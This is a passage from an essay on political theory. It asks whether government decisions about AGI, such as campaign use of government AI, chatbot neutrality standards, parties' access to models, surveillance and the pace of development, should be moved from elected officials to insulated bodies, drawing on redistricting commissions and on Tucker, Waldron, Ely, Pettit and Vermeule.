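| Domestic surveillance | The executive and security agencies | Yes, when aimed at opponents | Yes, perhaps severely | Rarely | Similar conflict, but too secret for a commission |
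| Overall pace of development | Different companies, workers and patients, depending on the pace | Hardly | Not usually | The pace, but not the motive | Weak |

Using the government's AI in a campaign comes closest to politicians drawing their own districts, because only the party in office can do it. A ban is easy to state, and a party that expects to lose power someday has reason to accept it. US law already bars most federal employees from using their official authority to influence elections, though it exempts the president and vice president.

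Less blatant cases are harder to judge. Suppose that, a month before an election, a benefits agency's chatbot tells ten million people about a new payment and credits the president by name. Somebody has to decide whether this is public information or campaigning, and the president's staff have a stake in the answer. Outsiders would also need records of what the chatbot told people to judge the case. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often forbid the AI company to retain any data. The company then cannot check how an agency used its model, and the agency's logs may be the only evidence.

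Political neutrality standards create a similar conflict if they cover the chatbots that voters use, because the government would be deciding how those chatbots may discuss the government. Outsiders could at least test the results by asking hundreds of questions about each party, changing only the party's name, and comparing the answers. It would be harder to agree on what the answers should be. A neutral account of a tax cut might give both sides equal space, or it might follow what most economists think. People also disagree about what makes a district map fair, but they can agree on how many seats each party won.

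Forethought favors refining and codifying the existing requirement that federal AI be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but considers current ways of measuring those qualities insufficient. Tests might also detect a slant without identifying its source. The Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine the administration secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release, but gives no example of this happening.

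In the center's other hypothetical, the administration names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to the latest models before an election, refuses the Democrats the same status and tells nobody. The June order lets officials help choose the partners, but to support secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A party committee would be an odd choice for that purpose, though officials could point out that hackers target political parties.

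A body insulated from electoral politics is well suited to deciding the parties' access to AI models because equal treatment provides a clear baseline. Anyone with a published list of partners could check whether both parties get the same model on the same day and terms.

Legislators also need access so they can see how the executive uses its own AI. Forethought observes that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to do this, and that much of the relevant work is secret. Party loyalty also distorts oversight. Tushnet, discussing the jurist Hans Kelsen's case for constitutional courts, explains that a legislature controlled by the executive's party would not investigate the executive's threats to the constitution, while one controlled by the opposition would exaggerate them.

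*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, predicts more congressional oversight in the coming year, now that Democrats have won both houses. The extra scrutiny would come from a change in party control, whether or not the government's use of AI has become more dangerous. A right of access that belonged only to the majority would therefore be least useful when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency.

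Approving model releases close to an election partly resembles drawing districts. Officials could delay a model that might embarrass the government or speed up approval of one from a friendly company. The Center for American Progress says a president could also restrict one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The president can dismiss the NSA director, who decides which models the June order covers. But delay does not help every incumbent, and officials have good reasons for many delays.

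Outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials restricted an AI model for electoral advantage or for legitimate reasons. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not become the long-term default. This shows that officials can influence a release, but not that they had the midterms in mind. The Center for American Progress, a severe critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

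The latest outside checks do little about this problem. On December 3, the six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The companies' auditors may find a dangerous model, but they are poorly placed to find out why officials approved one company's model and delayed another's.

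Banning all model releases in the weeks before an election would remove some of the officials' discretion, but it would favor whichever company or campaign already had the best models. Leaving old district maps in place similarly favored the incumbents who had won under them.

Domestic surveillance creates at least as serious a conflict of interest as redistricting. A government that could read its opponents' messages could learn their plans and look for grounds to prosecute them. Forethought warns that cheap data processing could allow the prosecution of political enemies on an unprecedented scale. The victims might never learn how the government had found them.

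Yet a redistricting commission works in public, and the police can't publish a list of the people they are watching. A court that approves warrants in secret is a closer model. The United States created one for foreign intelligence in 1978, after a Senate committee led by Frank Church exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. Forethought suggests that agencies log all their use of AI and that software alert such a court, or a congressional committee, to suspicious activity. It argues that AI could be much easier to audit than people, because AI systems reason in writing and create records automatically. That advantage would shrink if models reasoned more without writing it down.

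Elected officials could still decide how much surveillance the law allows, because they can debate general limits in public without choosing whom to watch. The conflict of interest is most serious in the choice of targets, so the argument for insulating decisions from electoral politics is strong for that choice and much weaker for the rest of surveillance policy.

Decisions about the overall pace of AI development resemble redistricting least. Faster progress might please investors and patients while some workers lose their jobs, and a government could gain or lose votes by supporting it. Those gains and losses depend mainly on whether voters like the results, so the argument's first premise excludes them. A president might encourage an AI boom before an election, but presidents have the same temptation with taxes and public spending. There is no neutral pace to use as a baseline, and governments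 have to keep making the decision.

A government project to build AGI could be an exception if speeding it up gave the president sole control of a system nobody else had. The danger would then come mostly from the president's exclusive access, and slowing the project would only postpone that danger.

The six decisions differ so much that a proposal to insulate "AGI decisions" as a group is too broad to accept or reject. Supporters could rightly object to a president using government AI to win an election, and opponents could rightly object to unelected experts deciding how fast the economy changes. Advocates of insulation therefore have to argue for it decision by decision, and sometimes for only part of a decision. For example, voters can reasonably want control over the pace of AI without wanting the White House to choose which party gets the best model.

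### Whether larger stakes make up for a weaker resemblance

Someone might object that AGI decisions should be insulated from electoral politics even where they only weakly resemble redistricting, because the danger is greater. A gerrymander shifts a few seats, whereas misuse of AGI might let a government escape elections altogether.

A simple formula helps to test this reply:

net benefit of insulation = (chance of serious harm under officials − chance under an insulated body) × size of the harm − value of the electoral control given up.

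Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials would cause serious harm 10 percent of the time and an insulated body 6 percent. If the harm is 100 units and electoral control is worth 10, insulation prevents 4 units of harm on average but gives up 10 units of value. If the harm is 1,000 units, insulation prevents 40 and is clearly worthwhile, so the reply is right to that extent.

But if the insulated body would cause harm 12 percent of the time, insulation would add 2 units of harm in the smaller case and 20 in the larger one, on top of the lost electoral control. Larger stakes therefore increase both the benefit of choosing the safer decision-maker and the harm from choosing the wrong one.

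Redistricting provides evidence about whether officials or a board would be the safer decision-maker. The evidence is most relevant to matters such as political parties' access to AGI, where the conflict of interest is similar and outsiders can check whether the parties are treated equally. Larger stakes strengthen the case for a board on those matters. The record of redistricting commissions provides much less guidance about whether a board would approve models more wisely than officials do, or choose a better pace of development. Without other evidence, the size of the danger doesn't show that a board would reduce it.

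The example also assumes that electoral control is worth the same 10 units however much is at stake. But people have more reason to want a say in a decision that could transform their work and safety than in one that moves a district boundary. Larger stakes therefore strengthen the case for electoral control too, especially over the pace of development.

The reply is more convincing about harm that voters could not reverse. Missouri's voters were able to reject a map they disliked, but voters could not easily remove a government that had used AI surveillance to destroy the opposition. A country that waited for evidence as good as that on redistricting might act too late. But it could, for example, require a court's approval before the government watched a political opponent, rather than hand the whole decision to a board. The court could then block an abuse without gaining the power to start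 surveillance itself. Requiring approval is less attractive when delay could be just as dangerous, such as when deciding whether to shut down a model that is attacking a power grid.

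## Whether choices about values may be taken from elected officials

Giving both parties the same access to government AI requires little argument about values, because nearly everyone accepts equal treatment as the standard. Most other AGI decisions involve choices about values, and a board that knows more about AI than the public has no obvious right to overrule the public on those. But drawing electoral districts also involves choices about values, and many democracies have taken that job from elected officials. Either those democracies have made a mistake, or a conflict of interest can sometimes justify taking a choice about values away from elected officials.

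### What Tucker would let an independent agency decide

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may give power to an agency outside the day-to-day politics of both the legislature and the executive. He has three main criteria. The public must broadly agree on the policy's purpose. The government must have trouble making a credible commitment, as when it promises low inflation and nobody believes it. And the agency must not make big choices about distribution or society's basic values. By these criteria, financial stability is a suitable job for an independent agency. Taxes and social security are not, and neither is environmental policy, because people disagree too much about its aims.

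Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reproduces a longer list of conditions from Tucker's book. The legislature must be able to specify the goal and oversee the agency's work. The agency's tools must be likely to work, and there must be experts outside the agency who understand them. Society must offer enough prestige that officials will want to be known for doing the job well. The agency must also not make big choices that "materially shift the distribution of political power".

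Neither list treats expertise as enough reason to insulate a decision from elected officials. The reason, Tucker explains in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, is that experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. A legislature that does not understand AI therefore has a reason to hire expert advisers, but not to let them make its decisions.

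Some narrow AGI decisions come close to meeting the criteria. Almost nobody wants AI to help terrorists make a biological weapon, just as almost nobody wants high and volatile inflation. There is also a commitment problem, because a government might promise strict safety tests and then relax them when a rival country pulled ahead. Under Tucker's approach to financial stability, politicians would decide, or at least approve, how severe a crisis the financial system must withstand, and the agency would keep the system strong enough to withstand it. For AI, a legislature could similarly decide how much risk of catastrophe the public should bear, and an agency could test models against that limit. The main obstacle is that the science of risk assessment is still immature, so nobody can be confident that the agency's tools would work.

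If the legislature does not set the limit, the agency has to make the value judgment itself. Tucker criticizes US laws with vague goals, such as the one telling the environmental regulator to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety". Amodei's proposal to let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk would have the same weakness unless the law said how much risk was acceptable.

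The pace of AI development fails the criteria most clearly. Public preferences are hardly settled when some members of Congress want to ban AGI and the president prefers voluntary agreements with the companies building it. Faster development could also shift income from workers to investors. A commitment problem would not be enough to justify insulating this decision from elected officials, because such problems occur in every part of government, as Tucker notes in his essay for The Regulatory Review. If they were enough, independent agencies could end up deciding nearly everything.

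Decisions about political neutrality standards and the surveillance of opponents can shift political power. Tucker's criteria would therefore leave them to elected officials, but incumbents have a conflict of interest in these decisions for the same reason. The criteria thus rule out insulation where the argument from conflict of interest is strongest. Tucker had central banks and regulators mainly in mind, and his criteria rest on the assumption that elected officials are fit to make the choices an agency may not. He lists the fair judging of individual cases as a separate reason for insulation, but adds that this reason cannot justify a power to issue rules. It could support an independent tribunal to decide whether a president had misused government AI in a campaign, but it would not entitle the tribunal to define misuse.

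### The argument from equality

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers a more basic reason to leave choices about values to elected bodies. *The Ghost of John Hart Ely* (Doerfler and Moyn, 2022) illustrates it with the US dispute over whether voters must show identification. Suppose courts were less likely than legislatures to allow an identification requirement. Liberals would probably see that as a reason to let courts decide, and many conservatives would see it as a reason not to, so neither side could use it to persuade the other. Waldron concludes that people who disagree about the right result should choose between institutions by how democratically each one makes decisions. Legislators regularly face the voters, while judges are connected to them only indirectly, through the officials who appoint them.

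Voters elect a legislature by majority vote, and its members settle their disagreements the same way. Majority rule gives every person's opinion equal weight. It also favors neither option in advance, whereas under a 60 percent rule, 41 percent of voters could keep an old law that the other 59 percent wanted to change. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, only majority rule has both properties and also responds in the right direction when someone changes sides, so that a single vote can break a tie.

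This argument applies to the pace of AGI. Two citizens may understand the evidence perfectly and still disagree about whether to accept more danger for an earlier cure. A board of seven experts would probably have to settle the question by majority vote too, but millions of people would have no vote. Waldron makes the same point about the US Supreme Court, whose nine justices also settle their disagreements by majority vote.

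Waldron also doubts that *nemo iudex*, the maxim that no one should judge their own case, can justify taking decisions from the majority. Somebody must have the last word, and whoever has it decides whether their own view is acceptable. The pace of AGI affects everyone, so barring people from deciding matters that affect them would disqualify the whole population, experts included. The maxim is useful only against people with a special stake. Incumbents have such a stake in how votes are converted into seats and in what a public chatbot tells voters about the government, but they have no comparable stake in the pace of AGI.

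The equality argument depends on certain conditions. Waldron assumes that elections and legislatures work reasonably well and that most people take one another's rights seriously. Doerfler and Moyn doubt that Americans still have the mutual respect this requires. For AGI, the condition about elections matters more. Elected officials get their authority from the equal votes that put them in office. If they use it to make some votes count for less, or to hide from voters what the government is doing, they weaken the only reason the argument gives for letting them decide. The argument therefore supports letting elected officials control the pace of AGI, but not letting incumbents control the rules of their own re-election.

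### Conflicting values in a district map

District boundaries are among those rules, and drawing them involves many choices about values. Suppose that party A has 300 of a state's 500 voters, party B has 200, and the state needs five districts of 100 voters each. Here are three possible maps.

| Map | A's voters in each district | Seats for A | Evenly split districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 5 | 0 |
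| Proportional | 90, 90, 90, 15, 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Competitive | 100, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 1 to 5 | 4 |

The even map gives A every seat with 60 percent of the votes, although it looks impartial. The proportional map gives each party its fair share of seats, but everyone knows in advance who will win each district. The competitive map gives most voters a real contest, but a slight swing could give B four of the five seats with barely more than 40 percent of the votes. Arithmetic can't determine which of these sacrifices is worth making.

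Real mapmakers have more goals to balance. A compact district may cut through a town. California defines a "community of interest" as a connected population with common social and economic interests. Such a community may vote so heavily for one party that keeping it together makes the district safe for that party.

In *Redistricting Commissions*, the political scientist Bruce Cain (2012) shows how differently states have ranked these goals. California's constitution puts equal population first, followed by the Voting Rights Act, connected territory, respect for cities and communities of interest, and compactness. It does not list competitive districts as a goal, while Arizona's constitution lists them as a lower priority. Cain questions how much room Arizona's commission had to create competitive districts once it had preserved those with minority majorities, which are seldom competitive.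 In 2005, 70 percent of Ohio voters rejected a plan that would have required the state to use the qualifying map that scored highest on a formula for competitiveness.

California's first commission could not satisfy everyone either. Compared with the old congressional map, its map had one more district in which Latinos were a majority of adult citizens, but a leading Latino legal group wanted more. The share of competitive congressional districts rose from 5 percent to an estimated 18 percent. Cain calls the result "reasonably imperfect" and writes that the commissioners could almost certainly have done better on any one goal if they had emphasized it.

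Californians kept some control over these value judgments by approving the ranking before the commission drew any lines. Cain recommends that states set such goals at least four years before the next redistricting, when people are less able to tell whom the goals will help. But Doerfler and Moyn point out that the usual neutral criteria allow many different maps, and that mapmakers can largely foresee which party each one would favor. So even with a ranking, commissioners make value judgments of their own, within the limits voters have set.

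If these commissions are legitimate, Tucker's ban on letting insulated bodies make big choices about values or political power must have exceptions. Democracies have good reason to leave such choices to elected officials, who represent the public, but that reason is much weaker when the officials are setting the terms of their own re-election. This exception is narrow because a commission chooses one map from a limited range, and the public can still replace the government at the next election. A board that set the pace of AGI would choose from a much wider range, and incumbents' conflicts of interest would not justify giving it that power.

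### Ely on policing political competition

John Hart Ely's theory explains why the rules of political competition might be a special case. Ely argued that incumbents can be expected to regulate elections to keep the "ins" in and the "outs" out. He therefore called elected representatives "the last persons we should trust" to judge whether the conditions of democracy exist. Judges have secure jobs and no seats to defend, so Ely considered them comparative outsiders who could police the rules more fairly. He would leave other decisions to voters and their representatives.

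One objection is that nobody can police the political process without judging the substance of its decisions. Ely wanted courts to protect minorities from prejudice, for example, but a court must first decide which hostile judgments are prejudiced. Doerfler and Moyn quote the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's reply: "One person's 'prejudice' is, notoriously, another's 'principle.'"

Election law has the same problem. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld limits on donations to candidates but struck down limits on what candidates and their independent supporters could spend. In 2010 it gave corporations' political spending similar protection. Some justices wanted voters to hear as much political speech as anyone would pay for, while others wanted to stop the rich from dominating the debate. The Court had to favor one idea of democracy over the other. A board deciding how much AI persuasion a campaign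 may buy would have to make the same choice, and studying AI would not settle it.

Doerfler and Moyn also draw on Justice Stephen Breyer's defense of winner-take-all elections. They ask why, if such elections are acceptable because they can produce stable governments, it is wrong to draw a map that protects the government from removal. This comparison goes too far. An electoral system can give extra seats to whichever party comes first, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the added stability is worth it. But a map that the present majority draws for itself may give that party extra seats even in years when it comes second. People who disagree about how stable a government should be can still agree that the current winner should not choose who gets the advantage.

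Doerfler and Moyn's objection from experience is harder to answer. Ely predicted that judges would restrain incumbents, but in 2019 the Supreme Court's conservative majority ruled, with the liberal justices dissenting, that federal courts could not decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. Doerfler and Moyn conclude that Ely thought only about self-interest and forgot ideology. A judge gains no seat from a gerrymander but may still want one party's policies to win.

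Judges may even be worse than elected officials when political and judicial leaders agree with each other but not with the public. In 2016 a supporter of Bernie Sanders challenged the Democratic Party's use of "superdelegates", officeholders and other party leaders who could back any candidate for the presidential nomination. The supporter argued that superdelegates diluted ordinary votes and disadvantaged a grassroots candidate. A federal court quickly dismissed the challenge.

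Redistricting commissions have a better record than the Supreme Court, since those with the final say over maps have reduced partisan bias. Doerfler and Moyn say explicitly that their argument does not cast doubt on using them. Membership probably explains the difference. Presidents choose Supreme Court justices, often for their views, while a commission's map in California or Michigan needs support from members of both parties and from unaffiliated members. Ely was right that someone other than the winners should police the rules, but people with no seat to lose are not necessarily impartial.

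### Pettit on democracy and shared reasons

Pettit's defense of insulated bodies does not require separating process from substance. He calls a government democratic if it acts on reasons that the public shares. These are considerations that everyone in a public debate accepts as relevant, such as general prosperity, or the complaint that a plan would make life hard for the poor. "This would give my region an advantage over yours" does not qualify, and neither does an ideal that only some people hold. Pettit's account differs from the most familiar view, on which democracy is how a people asserts its collective will, and transferring a decision to unelected officials therefore makes a country less democratic.

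Agreeing on which reasons matter seldom settles how much weight each deserves. Pettit accepts this but argues that shared reasons may still support a procedure for deciding, such as a majority vote among representatives, an impartial committee or drawing lots. Two citizens could agree that compactness and competition both matter, disagree about which matters more, and still agree that the governing party should not decide. But if a vote, a committee and a lottery are all possible, Pettit's theory permits an insulated body without requiring one.

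Pettit thinks elections and arm's-length bodies guard against different mistakes. Parties competing for votes have a reason to look for policies that serve shared aims, so they are less likely to overlook a good one. Elections are worse at stopping policies that serve only a powerful group, so Pettit relies on courts, ombudsmen and independent boards to stop those. For AGI, this would leave parties free to compete over which public services AI should improve, while a tribunal would hear complaints that the government was using the same AI against its opponents.

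Pettit also applies the theory to moral questions in which incumbents have no such power to protect themselves. He assumes for the sake of argument that legal, regulated prostitution serves the common good better than a ban, partly because the law can then protect prostitutes from abuse. Most people still disapprove of prostitution, so a politician can win votes by attacking the government for allowing it. Pettit suggests that a body at arm's length from parliament should offer guidelines on which activities of this kind to legalize. By the same reasoning, such a body might advise on whether companies may build machines that could be conscious, because voters would have strong moral ideals about that question too.

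Nadia Urbinati (2010), in *Unpolitical Democracy*, criticizes the appeal of such "unpolitical" ideas to philosophers who support democracy but dislike what partisanship does to impartial judgment. She objects that they use deliberation to counteract democratic procedures themselves, and that their conception of democracy is negative. Pettit's comparison of citizens to newspaper editors is open to the second objection, because editors can reject or change articles but do not write them.

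Urbinati's remaining objection is that these philosophers treat political judgment as a kind of judgment designed for justice. A court should favor neither side before it has heard the case. But citizens deciding how fast to build AGI are choosing what kind of society they want rather than hearing a case, and taking sides is a legitimate way to choose.

These criticisms are strong against Pettit's proposal on prostitution and would also be strong against an expert board in charge of the pace of AGI. They are much weaker against an independent redistricting commission, because people who value partisan competition have as much reason as anyone to stop one party from writing the rules for itself.

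### Who should define neutrality for a government AI assistant?

Suppose that before an election, a voter asks a government AI assistant whether the government's recent tax cut has helped families like theirs. The assistant could give the main parties' best arguments equal space, follow the evidence even if the answer embarrassed one party, or decline to judge and give only official figures.

Each approach has political effects, though its supporters could call it neutral. Equal space helps a party with a weak case and may leave out small parties. Following the evidence hurts whichever party has made more false claims about taxes. Giving only official figures, which sounds safest, leaves out criticism of the government that publishes them.

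Incumbents should not make this choice alone, because winning an election does not entitle a party to decide what voters hear before the next one. Millions of people may learn about the government's record from the assistant, so a slanted standard could win votes and make the government's failures harder to notice. A governing party might insist on evidence while the tax figures were good, then demand equal space for each side when the figures got worse.

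Experts don't face re-election, and they could do some of the work better than anyone else. They could check the assistant's factual claims, compare its answers when the parties' names are switched, and measure what users believe after using it.

| Standard | Users left with a false belief about the tax cut | Party A's supporters who find the answers fair | Party B's supporters who find the answers fair |
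|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 12% | 90% | 90% |
| Follow the evidence | 5% | 90% | 70% |

Following the evidence prevents seven false beliefs per hundred users but lowers trust among B's supporters by 20 points. Experts can discover this trade-off, but their training does not equip them to judge whether it is worth making. Even an economist who knows exactly what the tax cut did has no special authority to decide how much accuracy a country should give up for trust.

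Incumbents' conflict of interest does not give experts the authority to make choices about values. If a mayor's daughter enters a singing contest, the mayor should not judge it, but that does not make the sound engineer the right judge. Anyone who wants experts to set the neutrality standard needs a separate argument for why the experts' values should prevail.

Randomly chosen citizens have a better claim to make these choices. Everyone has the same chance of being chosen, the members have no office to protect, and they can vote as equals after hearing from experts and all the parties. Pettit recommends a related method, the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative opinion poll, in which perhaps 300 randomly chosen people study an issue and then give their opinions. He proposes it for disputes such as where to build an airport, and only as nonbinding guidance for the government.

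A larger panel is more likely to reflect the majority view of the public. If 55 percent of the public prefers equal space, a random panel of 15 people would have a majority against it about 35 percent of the time. With 301 people, the figure falls to about 4 percent. These figures assume that everyone selected takes part and that nobody changes their mind, although the discussion is partly meant to change minds.

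Even with an equal chance of selection, people would not have an equal say. In a country with 200 million adults, a panel of 301 would leave nearly all of them without a vote, and those without a vote could not dismiss members whose decision they disliked. The panel's decision would also depend on who wrote its questions and chose the experts who briefed it. If the government did both, the incumbents' conflict of interest would return.

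| Who would decide | Stake in the next election | Claim to settle the value question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | Their own jobs | Voters elected them | They would decide how voters hear about their record |
| Experts | No office to lose | No better than any other citizen's | Knowledge does not settle the trade-off |
| Random citizens | The same as any voter's | Everyone had an equal chance of selection | Other voters cannot remove them |

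Of these three, the citizens should choose the standard and the experts should test whether the assistant meets it. A large panel of citizens would share the public's disagreements about accuracy and trust, but not the government's stake in the answer. The wider public would still need a way to overturn the panel's decision, such as a referendum, because the panel's authority comes from representing other citizens rather than from expertise. Voters could also set the standard themselves by referendum, or a legislature could set it if the opposition had to agree. The conflict of interest rules out letting incumbents decide alone, but it allows any of these arrangements.

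### A value choice from which no incumbent gains

Suppose the same government owns an AGI system and must decide which medical research the system should do first. A year of its work could cure either a painful skin disease that affects a million people or a rare cancer that kills 2,000 people a year. This choice matters more than the wording of a neutrality standard, and it depends at least as much on values. Doctors can estimate how much suffering each cure would prevent, but they cannot determine from medical evidence how many years of pain are as bad as one death.

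Neither cure would make the government harder to remove, and everyone could see which one it had chosen. The governing party might win more votes by curing the skin disease, but only because more people wanted that cure, which is not a conflict of interest. Elected officials should therefore make this decision, even if a panel of doctors would think about it more carefully. They could consult the doctors, or a random group of citizens, and would be free to reject the advice.

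The case would change if most of the skin patients lived in marginal seats and the government chose their cure for that reason. An independent body might then have grounds to stop the government from favoring those seats, but it would still have no special claim to decide whether pain or early death deserves more of the system's time.

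## Bias in the insulated body and other objections

Taking a decision away from incumbents helps only if whoever receives it is less biased and the gain is worth the loss of electoral control. These are the argument's fourth and fifth premises. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, the legal scholar Vermeule (2012) challenges them by attacking the maxim behind them, that no one should judge their own case. He calls it a "misleading half-truth" and suggests that one could call it a sham principle, "like a house that is made mostly of doors", because US law has so many exceptions to it. Legislators set their own salaries, federal judges hear lawsuits about federal judges' pay, and agencies rule on cases that they investigated and brought themselves.

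For Vermeule, a conflict of interest is not enough to justify taking a decision away from someone. One must also ask whether anybody could decide without a conflict, and whether giving them the decision would do more good than harm.

### Whether an impartial decision-maker exists

Sometimes it is logically impossible to find a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome. In 1816 the Supreme Court considered whether it could overturn state courts' rulings on federal law. State officials feared that federal judges would be setting the limits of their own power. Justice Joseph Story answered that the final decision "must rest somewhere", and that if federal judges did not have it, state judges would be setting the limits of their own power instead.

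An AGI board would raise the same problem of who decides the limits of its power. Suppose a law gave the board authority over any use of government AI that could affect an election, and an agency then wanted AI to write its letters to pensioners. If the board decided whether the law covered the letters, it would be ruling on its own power. If the president decided, the incumbent's conflict of interest would return. A court could settle the dispute, but it would then be making the final decision about its own role. A law that listed each covered decision would at least make such disputes rarer.

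An impartial commission could in principle draw district maps, but politicians usually have to create it, and they can rig its membership or powers to get the maps they would have drawn themselves. Vermeule draws here on Persily's *In Defense of Foxes Guarding Henhouses* (2002), which argued that nonpartisan redistricting, however attractive in theory, could hardly ever be turned into a lasting institution. Persily wrote that appointees would be beholden to whoever appointed them, or would be chosen because their intentions were well known. Politicians can also punish a commission that displeases them, as Arizona's governor and senate tried to do in 2011. Vermeule thinks such open confrontations are rare, but he expects the threat of one to influence commissioners who never face it.

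Commissions have since fared better than either scholar expected. Arizona's commissioner soon got her job back, and Michigan's lottery keeps politicians from choosing the members. Courts in Connecticut, Georgia, Maryland and New York also found Persily impartial enough to draw maps for them, according to FairVote's *Scholars like Nathaniel Persily Shouldn't Count Out Fair Voting*.

But the best commissions came from ballot initiatives, and the United States has no national ballot initiative. Congress and the president would have to create a federal AGI board themselves, even though it would limit their power. Vermeule's objection is therefore stronger against such a board than against the redistricting commissions he had in mind.

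Vermeule's other main example is independent agencies, such as the National Labor Relations Board. Their members serve staggered terms, and the president can dismiss them only for cause. He cites evidence that presidents typically control policy at these agencies by the end of their first term, partly because they appoint members with predictable views.

Longer terms would slow this down, but they bring a different bias. James Landis, who defended the new agencies of the 1930s, complained that judges with secure jobs imposed the opinions of "the day before yesterday". This is a serious problem for AI because someone who joined a board in 2022 for a fourteen-year term would have formed many of their views before chatbots were in common use, and would still be voting in 2036.

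### What impartiality costs

Vermeule argues that using an impartial body, even where one is available, may sacrifice expertise, the independence of other institutions, or "energy", his term for the motivation to act. Legislators who draw their own districts know the communities in them, and they may not be able to convey all of that knowledge in a report to a commission. Courts face a similar choice with juries. Medieval English courts chose neighbors as jurors because they knew about the case, whereas modern courts exclude people for that reason.

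Most of the expertise on AGI is inside the companies. Excluding a president from a decision about a model would remove little technical knowledge, but excluding everyone with ties to the industry would remove much of it. The trade-off Vermeule describes is therefore a weak defense of politicians, but a serious problem for anyone choosing board members.

The trade-off with independence goes back to the Constitutional Convention of 1787. James Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to set their own pay. But he and others feared that the states would control Congress if they paid its members. "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid," Alexander Hamilton warned. The delegates let Congress set its own pay.

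Someone will have to choose the AI that congressional staff use to investigate the president. Legislators might pick a system that helped their own campaigns. But if an office under the president or a board that Congress is supposed to supervise made the choice, Congress could end up depending on the people it was investigating. Letting legislators choose, despite their self-interest, may be the smaller risk.

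Rivals can also keep each other honest without a referee. Vermeule notes that in the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, players call the balls on their own side of the net. Each has a reason to be fair because the other can retaliate. The arrangement breaks down late in the match, when little time remains for retaliation and the points matter most.

Political parties restrain each other because each expects the other to hold power eventually. This restraint could fail with AGI. An incumbent who believed that controlling the technology would keep their party in office for decades would have little reason to fear what the opposition might do with it later.

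Vermeule offers three rules of thumb for these trade-offs. Designers should ask what an extra precaution adds to the checks already in place. They should aim for some of each value instead of maximizing impartiality. They should also look for substitute protections, which leave the decision with the same body but make abuse harder. For instance, the framers let each house of Congress expel its own members but required a two-thirds vote so that a bare majority could not throw out its opponents.

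An invented numerical example illustrates the first rule. Officials' self-dealing over an AI decision would cause 10 units of harm under existing checks, and a legislature considers adding three precautions in turn.

| Added precaution | Harm that remains | Harm prevented | Cost to other values | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the officials' reasons | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Require the opposition's consent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
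| Give the decision to an insulated body | 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The legislature should stop after the second precaution. The third would reduce self-dealing further, but it would prevent only 1 unit of harm at a cost of 4. If the harm were ten times as great and the costs were the same, the third would prevent 10 units and be worth adding.

The argument about AGI survives most of Vermeule's criticism because its fourth and fifth premises already require the comparison he wants. But it no longer supports a presumption in favor of an insulated body. A president's stake in a decision shows that some precaution may be needed, but one less drastic than an insulated body will often be enough.

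### Whether the argument proves too much

Nearly every policy affects somebody's chance of re-election. Limiting the argument to decisions that help incumbents whether or not the public approves would exclude popular tax cuts, but it would still cover many decisions, including the ordinary policies that Levinson and Sachs show incumbents use to entrench themselves. In a summary for the blog OnLabor, Sachs gives the example of white conservatives in the South, who used restrictive labor law this way in the 1940s. A rule that let companies replace warehouse workers with AI could have a similar effect if it shrank a union that paid for one party's campaigns. If that were enough to disqualify elected officials, an insulated body would soon be making economic policy.

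Defenders of the argument can reply that only decisions that make incumbents harder to remove should qualify. Suppose a government has a 90 percent chance of losing office when most voters want it gone. A popular tax cut does not change that chance, because it affects what voters want rather than whether they get it. A gerrymander that lowered the chance to 70 percent would qualify, and so would using AI to spy on the opposition's campaign.

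The test also handles policies that change who votes badly. Mayor Curley of Boston drove his opponents out of the city, and most of the remaining voters wanted him. The chance of removing an unpopular mayor may not have changed, so the test could miss his case. Measuring against the electorate as it stood before the policy would flag Curley, but it would also flag housing and immigration policy, which change who votes in a place for many legitimate reasons.

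The other case is a government chatbot that plays down bad news. If it works, fewer voters want to replace the government, so the chatbot gets the same result on the test as a tax cut. Also asking whether a challenger could compete for the same votes by the same means solves most of this problem. An opposition party can promise its own tax cut, but it cannot put its message into the government's chatbot.

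The warehouse rule is still a hard case, since it might lower the government's chance of being voted out by a percentage point or so. Levinson and Sachs ask why public law condemns entrenchment through election rules but ignores or excuses entrenchment through ordinary policy. One practical reason is that a body with the power to stop every such policy would have to judge the side effects of almost all legislation. It is better to leave the hard cases to elected officials and accept that some self-dealing will go unchecked. The objection therefore defeats a broad version of the argument, but not one limited to a short list of decisions, such as the use of government AI in campaigns.

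### The insulated body's own conflicts of interest

The most famous English case on *nemo iudex* concerned a body of experts. In Bonham's Case of 1610, a chartered college of physicians claimed the power to fine or imprison anyone who practiced medicine without its license. The judge, Edward Coke, objected that the college's officers were "judges, ministers, and parties" all at once. Vermeule adds that the college apparently kept part of the fines.

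An AI standards body funded by the leading companies would have much the same problem. It might write tests that its founders could easily afford but that would bankrupt a new competitor. A public board would have less reason to do this, but many of the people qualified to serve would have ties to an AI company. Excluding them all would protect the board from bias, but it would also leave out people who understand the models.

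Redistricting reformers have relied heavily on exclusions of this kind. Cain recommends a version of New Jersey's informal arbitration system, to lower the partisan stakes and encourage coalitions, rather than more careful vetting and further tests of political purity. Arbitration could work for parties, which watch each other closely and want opposite things. AI companies are rivals too, but they might all want easy tests, in which case no participant would object.

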